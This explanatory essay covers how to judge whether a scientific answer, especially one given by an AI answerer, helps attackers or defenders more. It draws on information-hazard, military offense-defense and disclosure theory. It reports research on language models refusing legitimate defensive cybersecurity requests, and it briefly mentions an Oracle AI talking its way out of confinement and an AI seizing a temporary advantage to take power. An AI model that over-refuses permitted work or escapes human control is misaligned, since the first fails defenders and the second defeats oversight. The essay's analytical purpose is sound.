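# Judging whether a scientific answer favors offense or defense

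## What is being judged, and why an answerer would need to judge it

The offense-defense balance of a scientific finding compares how much it helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent that harm. The phrase comes from the study of war, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied it to knowledge to find out whether publishing AI research makes misuse more or less likely. The same problem now comes up whenever an AI system answers a technical question, because these systems answer almost anyone who asks.

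Suppose someone asks an AI system to locate the security flaw in a program that runs on millions of servers, and the system can do so. The correct answer names a file and a line. The program's maintainers can use that answer to fix the flaw, and a criminal can use the same answer to break into every server that hasn't yet been patched.

In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company acknowledged at the launch that the same abilities make such models dangerous in the wrong hands and very good at finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Until those flaws are fixed, defenders can use such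 a list to plan repairs and attackers can use it to choose targets.

### Answerers, items of knowledge and hazards

An answerer is an AI system that people use only to answer questions. The older literature calls it an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and studies it as a way to control a system more intelligent than any human. The paper finds that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges, and focuses on the risk that the system itself might have flawed goals. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) had already raised the possibility that a superintelligence with only a text channel to its human gatekeepers might hack or talk its way out. The problem at issue here would remain even if an answerer were truthful, obedient and content to stay confined,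 because people would still act on its answers.

An item of knowledge is one finding, method, design or explanation that somebody can release or withhold. For the server program, the fact that a flaw exists, its location, a working attack and the repair are separate items. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about AI research, where a team can publish the basic insight, the detailed results, the code, the data, the trained model or an easy-to-use tool, and each helps a different set of people. So people debating whether an answerer should "talk about" a flaw usually treat several decisions as one.

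Knowledge is dual-use if people can use it for both benefit and harm. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security weaknesses, which could be routine testing by the owner or the first step of a break-in. The label fits nearly all useful knowledge in computer security and much of it in chemistry and biology, so calling an answer dual-use is a reason to examine it more closely but is rarely enough to judge it.

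Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition is broad enough to cover both nuclear blueprints and film spoilers. He sorts hazards partly by their effects and partly by how the information is conveyed, and three of the ways of conveying it matter most for an answerer.

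A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general notion, because a capable reader can work out the rest; Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out a potent possibility, even one already in the open literature, because attackers have a huge number of possibilities to search and this shortens the search. Attention hazards are awkward for an answerer because a defender's most sensible question is often "which of these weaknesses should we worry about first?", and the answer also ranks the targets for an attacker. Refusing does not always help. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, since an adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

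### A comparison between two worlds

Bostrom's catalogue lists ways in which information can do harm, and he says plainly that it does not weigh those harms against the benefits. Judging the offense-defense balance means doing part of that weighing. An item favors offense if releasing it raises the expected harm from deliberate misuse, compared with not releasing it. It favors defense if releasing it lowers that harm. Write

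$$\Delta = E[\text{harm from misuse} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm from misuse} \mid \text{no release}]$$

and a positive Δ favors offense, a negative one defense.

Suppose a successful attack through the flaw in the server program would do 100 units of damage. If the answerer keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that criminals find the flaw and strike before anybody repairs it, so the expected harm is 30. If the answerer publishes the location, criminals learn it at once, but so do the maintainers, who get a repair onto most machines within days. If the chance of a successful attack is then 20%, Δ is 20 − 30 = −10, and the item favors defense even though publishing it gave criminals something they did not have. If the same flaw were in a device that nobody ever updates, and publication made a successful attack 80% likely, Δ would be 80 − 30 = +50, and the same knowledge would favor offense.

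In the "no release" world of this comparison, criminals may still find the flaw themselves or buy it, and so may defenders. Much of the difficulty in estimating Δ comes from guessing what both sides would have learned anyway, how well each can use what it learns, and whether a remedy exists.

Only harm from deliberate misuse counts. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside harm from careless use, unsafe defects, and what they call structural risks, such as military instability or unemployment. They suggest that their framework could extend to accidents, with negligent users in place of attackers. The narrower question is more tractable but leaves out some risks. A method for growing a virus might favor defense on this definition, because it speeds up vaccine research more than it helps attackers, and still cause an outbreak through a laboratory with poor safety standards.

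### Security effect and overall value

Whether an item favors offense or defense doesn't settle whether releasing it is a good idea. Shevlane and Dafoe say their framework leaves out the non-security benefits of science, including economic growth, quality of life, public oversight of research and the international ties that open science creates. They call the result one input to a decision about publication. An item that favors offense can still be well worth releasing because it also feeds people or cures them. Bostrom makes a similar point about medical and agricultural advances that cut infant mortality. They carry risks, such as overpopulation, but hardly anyone would conclude that the world should have gone without them. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it.

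Withholding information also has drawbacks that Δ does not measure. Bostrom observes that policies of restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose main source of power is access to secrets. People could suspect the same of a company that decides what its answerer withholds. An estimate of Δ therefore cannot settle a release decision by itself, though it may be the main consideration in the rare cases where the possible harm is enormous.

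### Why sorting by topic fails

The easiest substitute for estimating Δ is to look only at the subject and decline to discuss anything on a list of topics such as bombs, viruses and hacking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models refuse defenders' requests. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from somebody with a legitimate defensive purpose. Three language models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive and watered-down replies as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. System hardening, one of the most purely defensive tasks in computer security, had the highest refusal rate of any task,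 at 43.8%.

Those models are old now, and newer ones may well do better. Campbell and colleagues also labeled the prompts by keyword search, so some of the gap may come from what the students were asking for rather than the words they chose. They also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the alarming words and any claims of authorization scored 0.572, while one that saw a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models apparently refused prompts that were close in meaning to harmful material, as defenders' prompts often are.

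A single topic can also include requests that deserve different treatment. Linder and colleagues compared two requests for a way to make a script run automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Both belong to the same class in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Experts rated the Windows request low in risk and quite common among legitimate users, since a lot of ordinary software does this. They rated the Cisco request higher in risk, uncommon, and much harder to carry out without help.

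The worse defect of a list of dangerous topics, for an answerer that makes discoveries, is that somebody has to write it in advance. Bostrom points out that basic research in quantum and particle physics laid the theoretical foundations for the Manhattan Project. It is hard to imagine a list written at the time that would have included that research.

### Why the asker's intent is not enough either

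Models respond oddly to signs of the asker's intent, which might be a better guide than the topic. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different opening remarks, and all three refused one and complied with the other. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show the same thing in o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave full technical details in response to a neutral wording of a question and refused a blunter wording. In the student competition, models refused 21.8% of prompts with a statement that the asker had permission and 11.6% of those without. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from the refused prompts, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They guess that the models had learned to associate claims of authorization with attempts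 to trick them, which is reasonable because a stated purpose is easy to fake.

An answerer that could read intentions perfectly would still not know whether an item favors offense. Knowing that an asker means harm is a good reason to stop helping that asker. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, for example, a declared wish to hurt someone leads to a refusal even when the information is otherwise allowed. But an honest researcher can ask for something that, once she publishes it, helps criminals more than anybody else, and a criminal can ask for something that any library would give him. The balance between offense and defense depends on everyone who ends up with the item, so the asker's intent can settle it only if the answer can be kept to the person who asked.

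### Judging the effect of the answer

Developers have been moving from judging topics and intentions toward judging effects. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. They considered a policy such as "never answer virology requests" too conservative, but the alternative under the old approach was to risk giving out dangerous detail. The new policy depends on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Each response receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h × s. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, and an empty refusal gets little however safe it is. In OpenAI's own tests, this made models safer on dual-use prompts than refusal training did, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

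The safety score falls when an answer would help an attacker, but nothing in the product rises when the answer would prevent attacks on third parties. A response that counts as a severe violation therefore earns zero even if it would have stopped a hundred break-ins. Linder and colleagues propose counting the benefits to defense as well. Their experts rate each request for how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much skill it would otherwise take, how much the answer would strengthen a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Stated intent does not count. Their method is a way to organize expert opinion, and they acknowledge that it is not an objective measurement.

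Models are not yet consistent at the easier task of adjusting an answer to its risk. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on versions of the same task that differed in apparent intent. It found that some models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across versions, in some cases after a minor paraphrase.

An answerer that releases an item because it favors defense assumes two things. The first is that a panel of experts or the answerer itself can tell the sign of Δ before the release. Linder's annotators agreed fairly well on how much of an attack a request would complete, but they disagreed about the skill that some requests demand, and their ratings of legitimate use were highly subjective. They also rated requests one at a time, which misses an attacker who splits a plan into harmless-looking pieces. The second assumption is that the sign stays the same while the answer circulates,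 which may be a long time because nobody can recall a published answer. According to Anthropic, the speed of finding vulnerabilities limited progress in software security before Project Glasswing, but by May 2026 the limit was the speed of verifying, disclosing and patching them. Anyone who had judged that reports of flaws favor defense because repairs follow quickly would have had to check that premise again.

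## Offense-defense theory and the dispute over measuring the balance

Scholars of war have argued about the offense-defense balance since the 1970s. They can check their judgments against centuries of campaigns, far more evidence than anyone has about AI answers, yet they still disagree about how to measure the balance. Some doubt that the concept is clear enough to measure.

### Two questions about weapons

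Robert Jervis gave the theory its modern form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, a state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbors less safe, as often happens even when the state has no wish to attack. A country that buys tanks to deter an invasion also gains the means to invade. Its neighbor can't be sure why it bought them and buys tanks too, and both can end up poorer and less secure.

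Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Offense has the advantage, in his sense, when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. If offense has the advantage and nobody can tell the weapons apart, even peaceful states have to prepare to strike. If defense has the advantage and the weapons look different, a state can make itself safe without alarming anyone. A large enough defensive advantage can also keep states reasonably safe even when nobody can tell what a neighbor's weapons are for.

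People often merge these questions by asking whether a weapon "is defensive". Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to protect its troops on the battlefield, even though these missiles seem clearly defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them. Similarly, a country with a shield against nuclear missiles can strike first with less fear of retaliation.

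Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, counts nuclear weapons as an enormous advantage for defenders, because a state that can still devastate its attacker's society after absorbing an all-out strike is practically impossible to conquer. Many people had at first expected the weapons to help aggressors. On his account, a device that does nothing except destroy cities favors defense, but nobody could work that out from the device alone, because it depends on how cheaply a state can protect enough of its weapons to retaliate.

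### The balance as a ratio of costs

Jervis also suggested a test that somebody could in principle carry out with numbers: does a state have to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack? Sean Lynn-Jones built on the same idea in *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995). He defined the balance as the amount a state must invest in offense to offset what its adversary invests in defense. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), proposed a ratio for the case where the attacker wants territory:

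$$B = \frac{\text{cost of the forces the attacker needs to take the territory}}{\text{cost of the defender's forces}}$$

Suppose a country spends $10 billion on its army and border defenses, and an invader would need $30 billion of forces to break through. Then B is 3, usually written 3:1, and the balance favors defense. If $5 billion would be enough, B is 1:2 and the balance favors offense.

This definition separates the balance from the strength of each side. At a ratio of 3:1, the defense has a large advantage, but an invader with $100 billion to spend still conquers a country that spent $10 billion. The outcome of a war is therefore weak evidence about the balance unless one knows how much each side spent.

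The level of the balance is different from a change in it. A new weapon that cuts the invader's cost from $30 billion to $20 billion moves the balance toward offense, but the defender is still ahead at 2:1. People who say a discovery "favors offense" may mean either the change or the level. Comparing what happens if an item is released or withheld measures the change, so a finding can favor offense in this sense even in a field where defenders stay comfortably ahead.

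Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual. By that standard, a period could count as offense dominant even if attackers had to spend 1.5 times as much as defenders. He uses an example to show why departures from the usual level matter. If a state's forces fall from twice its rival's to half of them, the change means little when attackers need a 3:1 advantage to conquer, but a great deal when they need only 1.5:1.

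Scholars also disagree about which factors to include when measuring the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann include technology, geography, the size of the forces, nationalism, and how easily a conqueror can use captured resources. Van Evera adds diplomacy, because allies who come to a victim's aid make conquest harder. He judges that some military factors in Europe between 1856 and 1871 favored offense and others favored defense, but that conquest was fairly easy because Britain and Russia had lost interest in stopping it.

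### Is the idea too vague?

Before Lynn-Jones, Glaser and Kaufmann published their definitions, Jack Levy concluded in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) that the notion of an offense-defense balance was too vague and encompassing to be useful in theoretical analysis. Writers had used it to mean the ease of taking territory, properties of weapons, the resources an attacker needs, and the incentive to strike first. He also found that historians and strategists often disagreed about how to classify past periods.

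Measures of the offense-defense balance can conflict. Van Evera lists several for the military part alone, including the chance that an attacking force beats a defending force of equal cost and the ratio of attacker to defender losses. An attacker that takes a province but loses three soldiers for every one the defender loses looks strong by the first measure and weak by the second.

Glaser and Kaufmann replied by choosing one measure and specifying everything it depends on, including which two states are fighting and what the attacker wants. They argued that this balance can be measured because military planners already make the necessary estimates. In what planners call net assessment, they use the terrain and both sides' forces and likely plans to work out how a campaign would go.

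I think the reply to Levy succeeds on the definition and is weaker on the measurement.

A net assessment forecasts a war, and it can be no more accurate than the planners' beliefs about how the fighting will go.

### Does it matter more how people use the weapons?

Stephen Biddle criticized the theory on different grounds in *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (2001). He argued that the outcomes of battles depend more on how armies use their forces than on their technology. If so, listing each side's weapons won't show who has the advantage.

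His later book *Military Power* (2004) illustrates this with two battles. In March 1918, German troops broke through the British lines with the technology of the trench stalemate and no great superiority in numbers. They moved in small groups, used cover, and coordinated closely with their artillery, while the British had packed too many men into their forward positions. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had. Such equipment supposedly favors attackers, but the British failed to break through a deep, well-prepared defense.

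Glaser and Kaufmann define the offense-defense balance by assuming that both states act as well as their circumstances allow. The balance then describes what the technology and terrain make possible, so poor tactics do not change it. This definition is consistent, but it makes the balance harder to observe. Real armies make mistakes, so a historian who wants to infer the balance from a battle has to estimate how it would have gone if neither side had made any.

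Van Evera instead includes doctrine and deployment in the balance. On his account, technology overrode doctrine in 1914–18, while in 1939–45 German doctrine turned armored vehicles into an offensive weapon. He adds that a state can shift the balance by where it puts its troops. Between 1939 and 1941 Stalin moved most of the Red Army from strong defensive positions forward into newly seized territory, where it was better placed to attack Germany but far easier for Germany to attack.

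The same factor can favor offense at one time and defense at another. Van Evera thinks mass armies helped attackers by letting them sweep past border forts, but began to help defenders once they were large enough to cover an entire frontier. Researchers have since described a similar reversal for software, called offensive-then-defensive scaling. Van Evera also thinks popular governments made conquest easier before about 1800 and harder afterward, because cheap rifles, mines and machine guns had made guerrilla resistance practical.

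### What a statistical test can show

Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney tested the theory statistically in *Offense-Defense Theory: An Empirical Assessment* (2005). The theory predicts more conflict when offense has the advantage, so they compared estimates of the balance with the record of wars and lesser military disputes between states. They found little support for the prediction.

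This result counts against the theory as an explanation of war. It is less informative about whether the balance exists, since the test would also have come out this way if the balance were real but poorly estimated, or if governments had acted on mistaken beliefs about it. Van Evera had already argued for the second possibility. In his survey of Europe since 1789, war correlates only loosely with the actual balance but very tightly with leaders' beliefs about it.

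His defense of the theory makes the balance harder to judge, because if wars follow beliefs, the frequency of war can't be used to check whether the beliefs were right. His other evidence has a similar weakness. He takes the fall in the number of independent Chinese states, from two hundred in the eighth century BCE to one in the late third, as a clear measure of the offense's growing power. But a state that had become much richer than its neighbors could have conquered them even while the defense had the advantage, as the cost ratio shows.

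### The judgment that failed before 1914

The best-known misjudgment of the balance happened in the decades before the First World War. By then, accurate fast-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage at any point of attack. Defenders could also bring up reinforcements faster by rail, because invaders couldn't use the defenders' lines. The gauges differed, and retreating troops destroyed the track.

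According to Van Evera, all the European powers adopted offensive doctrines before the First World War, and their militaries persuaded civilian leaders and the public that conquest was easy. In 1913 General Joseph Joffre argued for a larger French standing army because reservists, who would take three or four weeks to mobilize, would arrive after the outcome was settled, but the war that began the next year lasted more than four years.

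European officers had strong professional reasons to judge correctly whether attack or defense had the advantage, and they had recently seen trenches and machine guns used in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Many of them noticed that the Japanese had attacked, suffered heavy losses and won, and concluded that determined infantry could still prevail.

Van Evera assessed both the real and the perceived balance in eight periods. "Overall" here combines military and diplomatic factors.

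| Period | Military factors favored | Leaders thought they favored | Overall balance favored | Leaders thought it favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Defenders | Neither clearly | Neither clearly |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders |
| 1856–71 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Aggressors | Aggressors |
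| 1871–90 | Defenders | Neither clearly | Defenders | Defenders |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | Defenders | Aggressors |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Leaders disagreed | Aggressors | Aggressors |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Neither clearly | Defenders | Defenders |

In the overall columns, leaders misjudged the balance only in 1890–1918. On the military factors alone, though, belief and reality differ in every period after 1871, when industrial technology was changing weapons fastest. The overall columns agree for 1919–45 partly because two errors cancel out in the average. German leaders underestimated the diplomatic resistance they would meet, while the other powers overrated the military strength of the defense.

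The mistakes of the 1930s were therefore partly the opposite of those of 1914. Few people outside Germany recognized how effective its combination of armor and infantry would be. Britain, France and the Soviet Union feared German expansion less than they should have and did less to stop it. A rule such as always discounting claims that the offense is strong would have helped in 1914 and done harm in 1938.

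Van Evera acknowledges that all of these codings are his own estimates, and he made them knowing how the wars turned out. Another historian might code several entries differently. The coding for 1914 would probably stay the same, since few people dispute that the trenches favored defenders. But the table records one scholar's judgment, so it can't be used as a measurement to check other people's judgments.

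He admits that he can't fully explain why people so often exaggerate the strength of the offense. One cause he describes is that militaries tend to inflate threats, and secrecy can leave them as the only ones able to assess them. The same would apply to any organization that both keeps the evidence to itself and makes the judgment.

### Many balances at once

Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance for a pair of states and a particular objective, so a world with many states and objectives has many balances. The Course Correct, an essay series that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, works through the consequences using three invented countries and invented numbers.

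If Countryland wants to seize half of mountainous Nationplace, the balance is 3:1 in favor of defense. If it wants the whole country, Nationplace's small population has to spread out to defend everything, and the balance falls to 1:1. Improving Nationplace's defenses against only the smaller invasion could then encourage Countryland to attempt the larger one.

The roles can also be reversed. Suppose that Nationplace has put its money into offensive forces and Countryland lies exposed on a plain, so that an attack by Nationplace costs a sixth of what Countryland would need to spend to stop it. That balance is 1:6. The essay multiplies the two to get what it calls the compound offense-defense balance, a concept it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann. Let a be the cost of attacking and d the cost of defending, with C for Countryland and N for Nationplace:

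$$\frac{a_C}{d_N} \times \frac{a_N}{d_C} = \frac{3}{1} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The product is below 1, so the pair as a whole leans toward offense. Countryland must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar Nationplace spends on defense, and six to resist each dollar Nationplace spends on offense. Nationplace has the advantage either way, but the spending ratio is twice as favorable to each country when it attacks as when it defends, so both have a reason to prefer attack. An analyst who looked only at Countryland's invasion plans, however, would have reported a 3:1 balance in favor of defense.

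The compound balance matters when either side might strike first. When the roles are fixed, as with a lone terrorist and the public, one ratio is enough. The compound balance also can't predict whether anyone will attack, or who will, since a state that finds attacking cheaper than defending may still prefer peace to both.

Now Countryland spends billions on border walls. Nationplace's attack becomes more expensive, the 1:6 ratio becomes 1:1, and the compound balance between the two rises to 3:1. By every measure so far, the wall has favored defense. But Stateground, on the other border, has a secret stockpile of highly contagious biological weapons. It has never used them because the disease would spread back to its own people, whom it can't afford to protect. The wall would keep the disease inside Countryland, so a biological attack becomes much more attractive.

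The essay supposes that the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50, then combines the two pairs with a geometric mean, √(3 × 0.02), which is about 0.24, or roughly 1:4. The whole system then favors offense after a purely defensive investment. This result depends heavily on the choice of average, since the arithmetic mean of 3 and 0.02 is 1.51, which would favor defense. The geometric mean gives the same verdict even if the ratios are inverted, but the essay acknowledges that nobody has settled how to combine balances. It suggests weighting conflicts by how bad they would be, or looking for any single conflict that passes a danger threshold.

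Buying the wall would be reasonable in some versions of this story. Countryland could ally with Stateground, or build better defenses against disease first, or the wall might not stop enough travelers to contain an outbreak. Anyone who claims that walls favor defense would have to account for these possibilities. The same is true of a published method or design. It reaches every pair of rivals at once, and it may help the defender in most pairs but help the attacker in one that matters more.

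### Does the balance change much?

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that the balance hardly ever moves. If he is right, its complications matter less, because one could assume that a new finding would leave the balance roughly as it was. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per capita worldwide from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year, but he sees almost no long-run trend, although the period runs from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. He argues that if technology often gave attackers or defenders a decisive advantage, the trend should show it.

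He adds that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have neither taken over the world nor disappeared. The cost of sequencing a human genome has also fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. He concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects AI to be different. His evidence on hacking dates from before AI models began finding thousands of serious software flaws, so it can't show whether the pattern has held since.

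Tabarrok's tentative explanation for the stability is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to secure their own machines. A technology that makes attack easier than defense, or the reverse, may therefore make little difference to anyone's overall position.

The reply *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. It treats the balance as a property of two parties and what they are fighting over, not a worldwide quantity like the concentration of carbon dioxide. A shift in the balance could also either raise or lower deaths. Offense-defense theory predicts more wars when attackers have the advantage, but longer wars when defenders do, and long wars can kill more people. The First World War strongly favored defenders and was extremely deadly. A flat death rate is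 therefore compatible with large swings in the balance.

Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, gave examples of those swings. Castles helped defenders until cannon could knock them down, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders again, and tanks then helped attackers. He thought the evidence supported a more modest conclusion, that shifts in the balance aren't the main influence on how often or how intensely states fight.

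The reply suggests looking at territory instead, because attackers with an advantage should absorb their neighbors. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four groups controlled 100,000 years ago. But this measure has the same problem as the count of Chinese states, because large states may have grown by being richer or better organized while the balance of costs stayed the same.

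A better objection in the reply is that a temporary advantage may be all an attacker needs. States have conquered and sometimes exterminated other societies during periods of superiority, and the victims were not helped when the conqueror later had to defend itself. An average over six centuries can be stable even if the period includes many such episodes. The author is particularly worried that an AI system could gain a brief offensive advantage over humanity and use it to take power permanently.

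Tabarrok's explanation also fails for some attackers. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered pathogen has nothing to defend. David Manheim concluded that if the balance has been stable because attackers must also protect themselves, we should expect that stability to break down when such people have biological weapons.

Another commenter, gwern, added that the graph can't show weapons that people could build but haven't, such as nuclear bombs designed to spread lasting radioactive contamination. No government has had a reason to contaminate land it meant to live on, and only a handful have been able to try, so the absence of these bombs from six centuries of data is weak evidence about what would happen if many more people could build them.

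## What decides whether knowledge helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether single items of knowledge help attackers or defenders more, a question that data on six centuries of war deaths can't answer for a researcher deciding whether to publish a particular design. Their framework lists the factors that make an item more or less useful to each side, and it builds on earlier work on computer networks and terrorism.

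### Why soldiers and programmers disagree about secrecy

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, tried to explain when each of two common views about secrecy is right. The Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" warned that careless talk helps the enemy. Computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity," meaning that hiding how a system works doesn't keep it safe.

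Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagined a homeowner who digs a pit in the path to his house and hides it under leaves. A first-time trespasser will probably fall in. Anyone who survives the fall, or sees a companion fall in, will step around the pit next time and can tell others where it is. The owner can restore some of the surprise by digging several pits, or by moving them between visits so that old knowledge no longer helps. A hidden camera stays useful longer because a burglar can walk past it every night without noticing it.

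A secret about how a defense works protects its owner only until attackers learn it by trying. An army may get one chance to storm a base, and soldiers who guess wrong about the minefield die. A hacker can probe a firewall or a copy of a commercial program thousands of times for almost nothing, then post whatever he learns. Publishing the program's design gives hackers little information they wouldn't soon have found, and it lets outside programmers look for mistakes.

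Swire developed the idea in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers by pointing out something they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source | Information sharing |
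| Helps defenders little | Public domain | Military and intelligence |

An army knows who its own people are and can order them to improve their defenses, so it gains little by telling the public. Disclosure helps defenders more when thousands of strangers run the same software and nobody can contact only the friendly ones or make them act. Swire thought that advocates of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, too readily assumed that disclosure barely helps attackers, improves the design of defenses, and spreads good defenses to other users. At least one of these assumptions often fails.

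### Two sides searching at once

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, to study when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They treated two types of information differently.

People can use general information to work out weaknesses that the government hasn't identified. Terrorists and the government search for these weaknesses at the same time, and releasing the information speeds up both searches. Terrorists who keep looking may find a better target, but they also give the government more time to fix things, so at some point they stop and attack the best target they have found. Whether the release was a good idea depends mostly on who searches more efficiently. Shapiro and Siegel think this is nearly always the government's side, because it can draw on universities,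 companies and independent researchers.

Two researchers studied the fingerprint system that American border officials used to catch known terrorists. Using public data on fingerprint readers, they found that terrorists could get through by degrading their prints. They also found that scanning more fingers from people with poor prints would improve the system, even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The program's managers had never considered that terrorists might degrade their prints, so they had never given the data to anyone who might have spotted the problem.

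Target-specific information reveals a weakness that the government already knows about. Here the crucial quantity is the chance, k, that terrorists know about it too. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds if the government keeps quiet. Suppose that publication makes certain that terrorists know, but also prompts repairs that cut the chance of success to s′. In a stripped-down version of the argument, where terrorists attack any weakness they know about, publication reduces the risk when

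$$k > \frac{s'}{s}$$

If publicity would halve an attack's chance of success, officials should publish once they think terrorists are more than 50% likely to know already. Shapiro and Siegel's full model has a threshold like this for every site, because protecting one site may lead terrorists to attack another that matters more.

One crude way to guess k is to ask whether a casual observer could see the weakness. Anyone can see that trains carry volatile chemicals past the US Capitol. If airport swabs routinely missed some class of explosive, however, terrorists would need substantial research to find that out, so officials should keep quiet about it.

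### What attackers gain from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe start with the knowledge that attackers would have without the publication, which they call counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover it themselves or learn it from another attacker who has. Publishing a method changes little if criminals could easily find it and they talk to each other, but it changes much more if the only people with the relevant expertise and equipment would never misuse them.

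Attackers must also be able to absorb what they read and apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe break this down into receptiveness, sufficiency and transferability.

Receptiveness is whether attackers will come across the work and understand it, which depends on the attackers and on how the author presents the work. For example, a video tutorial can reach very different people from a specialist journal paper that contains the same facts.

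Sufficiency is how much of what an attacker needs the publication provides. It could provide everything, or the attacker could still need money, equipment and years of experience. Officials often judge information by this factor alone, asking how many more steps a terrorist would have to take. Shapiro and Siegel object that the same information may save defenders just as many steps.

Transferability is how easily knowledge produced for defense can be used for attack, or the reverse. For example, an attacker can learn from a detector's design what to avoid. Two findings on the same subject can differ greatly in transferability. It matters most when research is clearly defensive, because nobody may think to ask how an attacker would use the result.

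### The attackers who gain most

The most skilled attackers don't need a publication and the least skilled can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the biggest gains go to a band in between, which they call the Goldilocks zone. One can write an attacker's gain roughly as

$$g = a\,(1 - d)$$

where a is the chance that the attacker can put the published knowledge to use, and d is the chance that it would have had the knowledge anyway. A clumsy gang with a = 0.05 and d = 0 gains 0.05. A leading one with a = 1 and d = 0.9 gains 0.1. A competent gang that lacks original ideas, with a = 0.7 and d = 0.1, gains 0.63.

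Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extremes. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so d is close to zero for every attacker and the leading gang's gain rises from 0.1 to about 1. In the "script kiddie" case, named after the slang for unskilled hackers who run other people's programs, almost anybody can apply the knowledge, so the clumsy gang gains nearly as much as the competent one. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* describes a recent example from December 2025, when attackers took publicly released code for exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, and targeted more than 50 organizations within hours.

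An answerer far more capable than its users could make a discovery that no human could make and then explain it in steps anyone can follow. Every attacker would then gain a great deal, not only those in a middle band of skill.

Researchers often release the parts of a discovery separately, which changes who benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the central insight of an AI paper matters most to capable groups that almost had it themselves. The code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. The trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

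Attackers already skilled enough not to need published knowledge may even lose when it is released. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys* describes how a new way of attacking websites at first profits only the few people skilled enough to use it. Once somebody writes a tool for it, unskilled hackers start using it too and profits fall. Defenders then fix the problem, which the most skilled attackers may welcome because they can find another technique and their weaker competitors can't. If so, counting the criminals who learned something overstates the harm.

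### What defenders need before they can benefit

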